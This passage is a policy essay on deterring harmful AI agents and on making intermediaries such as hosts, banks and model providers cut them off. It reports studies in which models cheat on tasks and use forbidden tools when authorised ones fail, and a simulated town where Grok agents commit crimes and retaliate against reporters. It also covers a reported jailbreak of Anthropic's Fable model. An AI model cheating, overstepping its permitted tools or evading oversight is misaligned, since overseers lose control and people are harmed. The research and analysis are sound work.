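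There is little evidence that current models respond to the threat of losses of their own. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined cheating on tasks. Among the three models that cheated, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68 to 86 per cent, while the rate was 67 per cent under a threat of shutdown. The experiment used the threat as a source of pressure rather than as a penalty for cheating, so this is only indirect evidence about penalties. A cue that somebody could prevent cheating reduced it in GPT-5.6 from 97 to 75 per cent of episodes, but made no real difference to the other two models. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers designed most of them after seeing the main results.

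Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, found a similar pattern across seven open-weight models and about 39,000 episodes. Changing what a model stood to gain or lose sometimes increased rule-breaking and sometimes reduced it, but changes to what it was able to do had a more consistent effect. When the authorised tool failed permanently instead of temporarily, models used a forbidden one more often in 18 of 21 comparisons.

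In some games, punishment even makes agents cooperate less. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone, and human players usually contribute more when they can pay to fine each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports the reverse for four of nine models, where contributions in the final round fell by as much as 53 per cent of what a player had to spend. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found a fall in contributions, but a slight one. Its agents often punished the players who gave most, though, and giving less is a sensible response to such punishment.

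Some experiments support deterrence. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, cite a legal simulation called *Law in Silico*, in which agents committed fewer crimes in single decisions when they perceived the punishment as more severe. They also cite a game of repeated donations in which costly punishment helped agents running on one model to keep cooperating. A single decision can show whether a model reacts to a described penalty, but not whether an agent changes its behavior after receiving one. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested the second question themselves.

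### Crime and punishment in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their test in a simulated town of ten agents, all using a Grok model from xAI. The town imitates an earlier simulation, Emergence World, where a population of Grok agents died out within four days. The researchers chose Grok because it was the worst case. An agent took one turn per hour of game time, using any of 39 tools to talk, work, vote or move about. Four of the tools let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The researchers did 79 runs across four studies and registered their hypotheses before each study.

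They also designed CoordX, the protocol they were testing, which signs every action and enters it in a shared record. The protocol can block an action before it takes effect or supply proof afterwards. The researchers declare this interest and have published their code and data.

Study 1 tested whether refusing crimes in advance would keep the town stable. In three runs under a strict rule, the system refused all 87 attempted crimes, so none occurred. One of these towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. Signing actions without refusing any made no meaningful difference to crime. In other runs, the rule allowed a small quota of each crime, and the agents never exceeded it. But in one of these runs, they used up their quota of intimidation and moved on to punching, so a rule has to cover every harmful action, not only the common ones.

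Study 2 compared refusal with punishment. Agents gained Influence, a score that also set their wages, by committing crimes. In two of the conditions, a victim or witness could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. In one, proof depended on witnesses, and reports succeeded at the rate at which New South Wales police clear up that type of crime. In the other, proof came from the signed record, and any genuine report succeeded. Over five runs of each condition, the agents committed 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 with witness proof, 260 with the signed record and none under the strict rule.

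This was a poor test of punishment, because agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. One agent, Anchor, also distorted the totals by committing 90 per cent of the crimes in Study 2. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The other nine agents committed 39 crimes with no enforcement, 18 with witness proof and 9 with the record, as one would expect if the threat deterred them. They could not have learned much from actual punishment, because there were only 11 reports in all five runs with the record. If the difference is real, it probably came from the prompt, where those agents read that a reported crime was always proven.

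In Study 3 agents could report a crime from anywhere, and they reported about one in three. The record proved 92 per cent of reports, while witnesses proved 42 per cent. The three reports that the record failed to prove did not match any crime. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 with witnesses, and crime was lower with the record in four of five pairs of runs. But sanctions had no visible effect on Anchor, the agent that received 54 of the 57. The median time before a sanctioned agent offended again was one hour of game time. Agents also committed 32 crimes against those who had reported them.

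By the researchers' own rough calculation, crime still brought a net gain, so continued offending does not show that w was zero for Anchor. An act of intimidation gained 80 points of Influence, and a proven report took away 210. With one crime in three reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points with the record and 34 with witnesses, so a *machina economica* would have carried on offending too. If agents had reported two crimes in five, the expected penalty with the record would have been 84 points, and a calculating agent would have stopped.

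There are better reasons to doubt that Anchor was calculating. When the researchers also switched off the effects of Influence in Study 2, crime fell in three pairs of runs and rose in the other three. If an agent doesn't offend to gain points, it is unlikely to stop for fear of losing them. In its reasoning, Anchor also treated a report as more conflict, which its instructions called for. Fatigue, injury or prison would eventually stop a person with the same taste for fighting.

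These results come from one model, a few short runs per condition and, in effect, one offender whose instructions rewarded conflict. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did no significance tests, and they accept that deterrence may work better where crime is more widely spread. The results are still relevant to real agents, because a criminal could give an agent instructions much like Anchor's.

### A referee that cheats

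The first three studies relied on an honest engine to judge every action. In Study 4 the agents belonged to three organisations, and Anchor's organisation hosted the platform in some runs. When the host was honest, there were no crimes. When the researchers scripted it to cheat, it let through 71 crimes by its own side, all of them Anchor's, and deleted them from the log. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against its agents but all 55 false reports it filed against innocent agents in the other organisations.

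The researchers repeated the same cheats with the shared record, where an action took effect only if the other organisations' computers accepted it. There were no crimes, and none of the 55 false reports succeeded. Both outcomes followed from the design, and the researchers treat them as checks that the experiment was working. The open question was how the agents would react to a corrupt host. Agents from the honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, though none had succeeded, and nobody proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation. The researchers had expected the victims to give up reporting or to strike back.

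Refusing an action in advance worked in these studies whatever the agent's motives, but the agents could not attack the protocol, and the strict rule only had to recognise four tools whose use was always a crime. Spoofing would be much harder to refuse, because placing and cancelling an order are each lawful and the crime lies in intending to cancel from the start. A system that refused every cancellation would stop the manipulation, but it would also prevent much honest trading.

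## The view that enforcement should move to intermediaries

In the simulated town, every action passed through one program that could refuse it. No single program checks everything real agents do, but the law could make the intermediaries they depend on, such as hosts, model providers and banks, responsible for cutting off agents that cause harm.

The law already holds third parties liable in some everyday cases. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Lichtman (2004) gives the examples of a bar that serves a customer who then drives drunk and injures somebody, and a car owner whose borrower causes an accident. The theory comes mainly from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) defines a gatekeeper as a private party that can disrupt wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, and gatekeeper liability as the penalty for failing to refuse.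 Ganuza and Gómez (2005) point out in *Should We Trust the Gatekeepers?* that some writers use the word only for firms such as auditors, which vouch for a client's reputation. Only Kraakman's broader definition covers a hosting company, which does not vouch for its clients.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman had in mind lawyers and accountants, whose clients need their help to commit fraud. He proposed four conditions for compelling someone to act as a gatekeeper, which *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes in full. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Second, private incentives to stop it must be missing or inadequate. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". Fourth, legal rules must be able to make the gatekeeper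 detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also took account of the costs to innocent third parties.

Penalties cannot deter an agent that is indifferent to losses, so its misconduct, if serious, meets the condition about penalties. But a penalty on its principal may still be practicable. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which is about corporate fraud, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, combined with the liability of those directly involved, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. That is hard to show when the principal is a company like OpenAI, which a court can find and which can pay. It is easier when the principal is abroad, insolvent or unknown.

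Whether private incentives are adequate depends largely on who gets hurt. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that online platforms have too little reason to stop harmful users, especially when the victims are outsiders, and that some platforms profit from those users. A hosting company also collects the same fee from a thief as from an honest customer. Concern for reputation provides some of the missing incentive. OpenAI deactivated its research prototype in July 2026, two months before Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company. But OpenAI's models were publicly known to have broken into Hugging Face. Hosting companies face less of this pressure because few people ever learn which one rented a server to a criminal.

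The condition about prevention has two parts, the wrongdoer's preferences and its market alternatives, and an agent's indifference makes only the first easier to meet. A closed account stays closed whatever the agent prefers. The second part is harder to meet because the agent or its operator can go to another supplier. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, adds that when wrongdoing is intentional, the success of gatekeeping depends largely on how easily the wrongdoer can avoid honest gatekeepers.

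Traders founded the New York Stock Exchange partly to keep out dishonest brokers, but in the early 1900s a broker it turned away could still trade elsewhere. Van Loo (2020) recounts in *The New Gatekeepers* that the exchange handled only a fraction of the trades even in New York, and that most deals took place in offices, coffee houses and the street. Federal law did not require every broker to register until 1983. An intermediary's refusal to serve someone works best at a chokepoint, a service that many people need and few firms supply, or where the law makes every supplier refuse the same people.

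The cost of detection has probably fallen since Kraakman wrote. Spier and Van Loo consider automated monitoring feasible for platforms, and give this as one reason economics no longer supports broad immunity for them. Automated monitoring isn't always accurate, though. Automatic safety filters turned away Hugging Face's staff while they were investigating the break-in.

### Refusing and reporting

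A gatekeeper withholds a service, while a whistleblower reports what it has seen to the authorities. Kraakman divided gatekeepers into bouncers and chaperones. In Zittrain's summary, a bouncer turns away anyone who fails a simple test, while a chaperone has a long relationship with a client, watches what the client does and tries to influence it. A payment firm that blocks transfers to wallets on a sanctions list is a bouncer. A model provider that followed an agent's work over several weeks and intervened when the agent went wrong would be a chaperone, a role that takes far more judgment.

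When people commit the crime, a report can be enough, because the police can arrest them and the arrests may deter others. When the crime is committed by an AI agent that is indifferent to punishment, a report prevents nothing until somebody acts on it, either by finding a principal who can be punished or by cutting the agent off. That can take days, whereas the agent in the earlier sanctions example paid the Iranian wallet within seconds.

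Refusal is less effective when the intermediary does not also report it. Van Loo describes a seller of securities whose auditor will not approve a fraudulent deal. If the auditor has no duty to disclose this, the seller can try another auditor. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, Congress made auditors report on their clients' internal controls, which in Van Loo's view made auditors a hybrid of gatekeeper and whistleblower. Intermediaries that deal with agents would probably also need to report the agents they refuse, because a refusal alone stops an agent only until it finds a supplier that has not been warned.

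### Large firms as enforcers

American regulators already make large companies police their business partners. Van Loo found the practice in technology, banking, oil and pharmaceuticals, the industries of the country's ten most valuable companies. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against the credit card issuer Capital One over a call centre it had hired. Some of the centre's staff had strayed from the bank's script and told customers that products were free when they were not. Customers paid about $140 million for the products over two years. The bureau found nothing wrong with the script but blamed the bank for poor supervision. Capital One paid $25 million in penalties and could not recover the money from the call centre. It also had to inspect its contractors and keep the right to drop any that broke the rules.

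Citibank went further and reviewed recordings of its telemarketers' calls. But the telemarketing firm knew which calls the bank would review, and used a misleading script only on the others. Citibank had to pay a $35 million penalty in 2015. An AI agent that could tell when its supplier was watching could evade the supplier in the same way.

These enforcers have power because they are the customer. A call centre that loses Citibank may go out of business. An auditor is a seller, so it risks losing the client when it refuses to approve a client's accounts. The companies that supply agents look more like the auditor, since they also lose a fee each time they refuse. But a cloud company with many customers will hardly miss one, and some sellers control access to a market. Amazon is one of these, because a developer shut out of its app store loses all the customers who shop there. The Federal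 Trade Commission held Amazon responsible for purchases that children made inside apps from that store, although other companies had made the apps, set the prices and kept 70 per cent of the money.

Regulators can use upstream enforcement alongside direct enforcement. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, they pursued both Transocean, which owned the drilling rig, and BP, which had hired it. BP paid close to $20 billion and Transocean $1.4 billion. Van Loo stops short of endorsing the practice, which he considers too new and too little studied for firm conclusions.

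### When liability drives out honest customers

An intermediary that has to pay for its customers' wrongs will try to pass the cost on to them. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warns that the higher price may drive away only law-abiding customers, because wrongdoers often have more to gain from the service. But liability also gives the intermediary a reason to monitor its customers and remove the wrongdoers.

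Suppose a hosting company has 100 customers, five of whom run harmful agents. Each of the five will cost the company $2,000 in damages and expects to gain $3,000 from the service. The other 95 would leave if the price rose by more than $50. If the company cannot tell its customers apart, it has to raise the price by $100 for everyone to recover the $10,000. The 95 honest customers leave, and the company must then charge the remaining five an extra $2,000 each. They stay because that is still less than the $3,000 each expects to gain.

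Now suppose a check costing $10 per customer would identify four of the five. The company spends $1,000 on checks, expels the four and pays $2,000 in damages for the one it missed. Its total cost is $3,000, or about $31 for each of the 96 remaining customers, so the honest customers stay. The same liability rule has the opposite effect because the company can now detect most of the harmful agents. This suggests placing liability only on intermediaries that can tell harmful customers from honest ones.

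How thorough the check should be depends on how many customers are dishonest. In Ganuza and Gómez's model of auditors and lawyers, a client is honest with probability α. The gatekeeper chooses a level of effort x, which costs C(x), and a dishonest client causes an expected loss L(x), which falls as effort rises. A gatekeeper that cannot tell which clients are honest should choose the x that minimises

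(1 − α)L(x) + C(x)

so it should make less effort when honest clients are more common. In the hosting example, the $10 check catches four harmful customers in five and so saves an average of $1,600 for each one. It is worth making if more than one customer in 160 is harmful. If only one agent in 10,000 were, it would be a waste of money, and the company would need a much cheaper check or a way to pick out the customers who deserve a closer look.

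Strict liability can also discourage an intermediary from monitoring. Kraakman's 1998 survey notes that a firm may avoid monitoring its staff because what it learns could help to prove the case against it. A negligence rule that requires reasonable monitoring removes this incentive. Ganuza and Gómez conclude that when gatekeepers can hide what they saw, a general standard of care may be enough, so that courts need not establish what the gatekeeper knew. Courts would then ask whether a hosting company made the checks a careful host would make, and the company could not escape liability by claiming that it had noticed nothing.

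Even an intermediary that can tell harmful customers from honest ones may refuse too many. If it is liable for the harm its customers cause, it bears that loss in full, but it bears only a small part of the loss when it turns away an honest customer. Hamdani, in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, therefore expected full liability to make internet providers censor too much.

### One agent and its suppliers

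Suppose a man in a country that ignores American court orders tells an agent to collect as much money as it can from small American companies. The agent finds out who supplies each company, then emails the company an invoice in the supplier's name with a new account number. Some of the companies pay. American courts can't reach the man, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter the agent.

The agent uses a commercial model to choose its targets and write the emails, so each step involves a request to the model provider. The program that tracks the victims runs on a rented server. The agent sends the emails through an internet connection, from a web address that looks like the supplier's. The victims' money arrives in a bank account or a digital wallet, from which the agent also pays for the model, the server and the connection. If the bank closes the account, the fraud stops bringing in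 money, and the companies that provide the other services will stop serving the agent once their bills go unpaid.

Each of these suppliers could be a gatekeeper, but we cannot tell from the theory whether any of them would be a good one. That depends on facts about each industry, so the table lists questions that need evidence. The last column matters because Kraakman's framework concentrates on misconduct and pays little attention to the rights of the people a gatekeeper keeps out, as Laidlaw (2010) objects in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*.

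| What the agent needs | What can the supplier see? | What can it refuse? | How fast? | How many rivals could replace it? | Who else is hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model, from a model provider | Does it examine requests, and can it tell a false invoice from a real one? | A single request, one customer, or all use of the model? | Before the model answers, or only after a victim complains? | Which other providers would accept the man, and would an open-weight model do? | Do bookkeepers with honest invoices lose access? |
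| A machine, from a hosting or cloud company | Does it know what a program does, or only who rents the server? | One program, or everything the customer runs? | How long does a shutdown take after a complaint? | How many hosts are there, and in how many countries? | Do other businesses depend on the same server? |
| An account or wallet, from a bank, payment firm or token issuer | Does it know what a payment is for, or only the sum and the parties? | One payment, or the whole account? | Before the money moves, or after it has gone? | Would another bank do, or a wallet that no company controls? | Do honest customers who look risky lose their accounts? |
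| Network access, from an internet provider or a seller of web addresses | Can it read the traffic, or only see where it goes? | One address, or the whole connection? | Can the agent change its address faster than the provider can block it? | How many other ways online does the agent have? | Do lawful websites share the blocked address? |

The number of rivals matters more than it may seem to. Suppose every supplier of a given service recognises and refuses the agent with probability d, n suppliers compete to provide that service, and each decides independently. The agent can try them all and needs only one to accept it, so it obtains the service with probability 1 − dⁿ. But it needs every one of k services, so its chance of operating is

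(1 − dⁿ)ᵏ

Suppose each supplier refuses the agent nine times in ten. With five suppliers for each service, the agent has a 41 per cent chance of obtaining a given service, but only a 3 per cent chance of obtaining all four. With twenty suppliers for each service, its chance of obtaining all four rises to about 60 per cent, although each supplier is just as careful as before.

*Multiple Gatekeepers* describes a similar arrangement in business deals, where lawyers, bankers and accountants provide interlocking protection against fraud. This protection is weaker if they all make the same mistakes. If one disguise fools every supplier, an agent gains nothing by trying more suppliers, but extra layers of protection do not stop it either, and about one agent in ten gets through.

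An operator can also do without some of the suppliers. If the man ran an open-weight model on his own computer, he would need only the account and the connection, and with five suppliers of each, the agent's chance of operating would rise from 3 to 17 per cent. File-sharing programs also became less dependent on intermediaries. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, whose software people used to copy music and films. Zittrain saw little practical effect, because the newest programs no longer relied on a central website or service that anybody could shut down. He expected pressure to shift to software developers, who might have to write programs that they could recall or alter after installation. The AI Kill Switch Act would put a comparable duty on AI companies.

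### Threatening those who can be threatened

The case for moving enforcement to intermediaries is strongest when its supporters do not promise to stop every agent. The law needs to direct its threat where it will have an effect. A hosting company has assets, a known address and owners who want to avoid losing money, so in the deterrence formula w is about 1 and a is large. Suppose the company would earn $500 from the man with the false invoices, and the fine for serving him without proper checks is $100,000. Even if regulators discover only one such failure in fifty, the expected fine is $2,000, so the company is better off making the checks if they cost less than $1,500. The same fine would not deter the agent, and would barely deter a man whom no court can reach.

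Regulators would also have fewer parties to watch. Anyone with a computer can run an agent, but large banks and cloud companies are easy to find, and many already answer to a regulator. Van Loo similarly argues, about the firms he studied, that an agency can supervise a company it already regulates more easily than a new class of businesses.

Even when threats cannot deter an AI agent, the company that supplies its account can incapacitate it by shutting the account off. That company does respond to threats, so the law can deter the supplier instead of the agent.

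## The view that control over intermediaries puts too much power in few hands

Critics of enforcement through intermediaries object that whoever can stop a harmful agent by closing its accounts can stop a newspaper, a charity or a business in the same way, often without a trial. A supplier that fears a fine will shut out harmful customers, but it will also shut out harmless ones if the official who could fine it wants them gone. A bank can usually close an account without giving a reason, whereas a court must hear people's defence before it can jail them.

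Intermediaries are easy to deter because they have assets to lose, and this also makes them easy for officials to misuse. An official may not even need a law that forbids what a customer does. Suppose a payment company earns $5,000 a year from a customer, and a regulator hints that keeping the customer could lead to an investigation costing the company $1 million. If the company thinks there is a one per cent chance that the regulator means it, the expected cost is $10,000, so the company closes the account, even though nobody has shown that the customer did anything wrong.

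### Hubs that a state can command

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how governments came to hold this kind of power. Newcomers to networks such as international finance and the internet connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can use the hub to watch others or to shut them out, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messages banks use to arrange payments across borders. The American government obtained SWIFT data after the attacks of September 2001 to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions and American pressure.

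A state that imposes sanctions rarely has to act against its target directly. Gordon (2025) explains in *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* that the state tells companies within its reach to avoid the target and threatens those that disobey. The French bank BNP Paribas alone paid $8.9 billion for breaking American sanctions. Companies' fear of such penalties is hard to undo. In 2016, after a nuclear agreement relaxed many of the sanctions on Iran, Secretary of State John Kerry met major European banks to encourage them to do business there again, but few did.

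Private companies can also regulate without a statute. In *Chokepoints* (2016), Natasha Tusikov studied informal agreements under which firms such as Google, PayPal and eBay acted against sellers of counterfeit goods when trademark owners complained. Officials in the United States and Europe had pushed for these agreements, which were not legally binding and went beyond what the law required. A seller who lost an account therefore had no statute to cite and often could not challenge the decision in court.

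Having many independent suppliers weakens enforcement, but it protects unpopular customers. In the earlier example, five independent suppliers left a harmful agent a 41 per cent chance of service. Suppose they are payment companies, and each wrongly refuses an honest but unpopular customer one time in ten. The chance that all five refuse that customer is then 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). Now suppose the law makes all five follow a single list that is as accurate as each company was. The harmful agent's chance of finding a payment company falls to 10 per cent, but the honest customer's chance of being refused by all five rises to one in ten. These figures assume that whoever keeps the list is honest. In the simulated town, the corrupt host protected its own agents and punished innocent ones.

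### From WikiLeaks to the sheriff's letter

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing American diplomatic cables. Within about ten days, Amazon had stopped hosting its site, and PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. No court had ordered this. Amazon acted after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff made inquiries, although it said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. PayPal cited a State Department letter telling WikiLeaks that it was holding the documents in breach of American law. The US Treasury could formally cut WikiLeaks off from American finance by putting it on its sanctions list, but in January 2011 it declined to do so because it lacked evidence that WikiLeaks met the criteria. The payment companies continued their blockade anyway. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor, the local partner of Visa and Mastercard,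 to resume processing payments for the firm that collected WikiLeaks' donations. The court based its ruling on breach of contract, so it didn't help anyone without such a contract.

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point to pursue merchants who took money fraudulently from people's bank accounts. It sent more than fifty subpoenas to the banks and payment processors that served them. Four Oaks, a bank in North Carolina, paid $1.2 million to settle a claim that it had ignored signs of fraud by a processor's clients. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a banking regulator, had published a list of merchant types it associated with higher risk, which included lawful sellers of firearms and payday loans alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders complained that banks were closing their accounts to avoid trouble. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice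 Department declared the operation over in 2017. In 2019 the FDIC settled with payday lenders who had sued it, acknowledging that some of its staff had acted against its policies but paying no damages.

People dispute how far the operation itself caused the closures, and the FDIC's inspector general judged the agency's role in the operation inconsequential. But a bank deciding whether to keep a gun shop as a customer would have seen both the subpoenas and the list, and would have known to close the account without being told.

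In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard about Backpage, a classified advertising website. Some of its advertisements sold sex, and some advertised trafficked children. Dart asked the companies to stop allowing their cards to be used to pay for advertisements on the site, and hinted at legal consequences. Both complied within days. He probably could not have got the same result from a judge, because federal law largely protected websites from liability for what their users posted, and he had already lost a similar lawsuit against Craigslist. In *Backpage v. Dart* the federal appeals court in Chicago ordered him to stop threatening the card companies. It held that he was using a threat of legal action to suppress speech, including lawful advertisements, without first proving his case. The order did not require Visa and Mastercard to accept Backpage's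 payments again, because it applied only to Dart.

In April 2018 federal agents seized Backpage, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering. The ordinary criminal process worked, but it took almost three years longer than the sheriff's letter. Such a delay does more harm when an AI agent can defraud people every day, so critics of chokepoints cannot simply tell officials to wait for a trial.

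### Threats by a regulator and rules of a card network

*NRA v. Vullo* is the US Supreme Court's main recent ruling on this kind of pressure. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates banks and insurers. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, she published letters urging both industries to consider how dealing with gun groups might harm their reputations. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

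In May 2024 all nine justices held that the NRA had a valid First Amendment claim if its allegations were true. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to leave it, but may not use state power to coerce them in order to punish or suppress the group's views. Courts should consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. Some of the NRA's insurance had broken New York law, but the Court held that this did not excuse the alleged threat.

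Although the NRA won on the legal principle, an appeals court held in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for her to know that she was breaking it. A later official could not use that defense so easily.

The ruling in *Vullo* does not help someone whom a private company cuts off without government pressure. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked payment companies to stop processing sales of games that depicted rape and incest. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, then removed many adult games and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Another shop, itch.io, hid all its adult works from search, including lawful ones nobody had complained about. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction. Valve, which owns Steam,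 replied that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand. So each company could name another as the source of the decision. No government had made a threat that a developer could challenge under *Vullo*, and the First Amendment does not bind Mastercard. After about a week itch.io began to restore free works, but it still had to look for payment firms willing to handle paid ones.

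### The order to cut off Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the American government used a chokepoint in AI itself. Anthropic was selling two versions of one model. Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 went to fewer customers with certain safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

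Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it cut off everyone's access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, though its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that businesses might find the models inside sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, where a foreign employee could reach them without logging in to Anthropic. Companies with only American staff could also lose service, even though the order did not cover them.

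The government argued that Anthropic had left it little choice. Its case comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration used export controls as a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety. A senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its unwillingness to address the problem had destroyed trust. Anthropic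 had itself argued that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted to a minor finding. The letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had described the jailbreak only orally. Anthropic understood the technique to be asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few simple, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a jailbreak that unlocked its abilities broadly.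 Anthropic accepted that no safeguard was perfect, and said it also monitored use and kept customers' data for 30 days to catch attacks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

The two accounts disagree about how much more Fable could do for an attacker than GPT-5.5, which a technical test could have settled. The government's best evidence is that the warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic did. The most useful fact for Anthropic is that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If those models were as capable, an attacker could have switched to one the same evening, and the order would have blocked Anthropic's customers without preventing an attack.

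### What the export rules allow

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls the authority for the order plausible and the facts murky. The Commerce Department had not published its legal basis, but it was probably relying on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover technology as well as goods, and they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

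It is harder to say what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. One candidate is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that anybody with enough computing power could use to run a copy. Rozenshtein thinks these fit the regulations best, but customers never receive them, because they only send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. A control on weights would therefore apply to the company's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers it needed to fix the flaw, but not to ordinary users.

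A second candidate is the dangerous output. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks. This definition might cover some of Fable's answers, but most people were asking it for something else. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

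The broadest reading treats any use of the running model as an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought existing law did not cover it. He took a side in the wider dispute by filing a brief in support of Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, but he considers this order easier to defend than the Pentagon's action.

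No court ever tested these readings. In late June the government let a first group of customers use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that about 100 organisations got access this way. Everyone else still had to wait for the administration's approval.

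On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls entirely in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July. Lutnick's stated reason, according to the Financial Times as cited by Engadget, was that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Fortune (2026) reported that he also wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That is a much looser condition than a finding that the jailbreak no longer worked, which the government could have cited if it had made one, and a future administration could interpret "alignment" to mean almost anything.

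Anthropic's users had no part in the dispute. Neither side complained about anything they had done. They could not see the evidence, and they got the models back when the company and the government reached an understanding.

### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

The same government was already in court over another attempt to cut Anthropic off. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how that dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth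 gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model on his terms.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth's announcement was a chokepoint measure because it used contractors' dependence on the Pentagon to isolate Anthropic, even if their dealings with it were entirely civilian. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department described the measure more narrowly in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work outside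 the Pentagon, which they could not have known from the February announcement.

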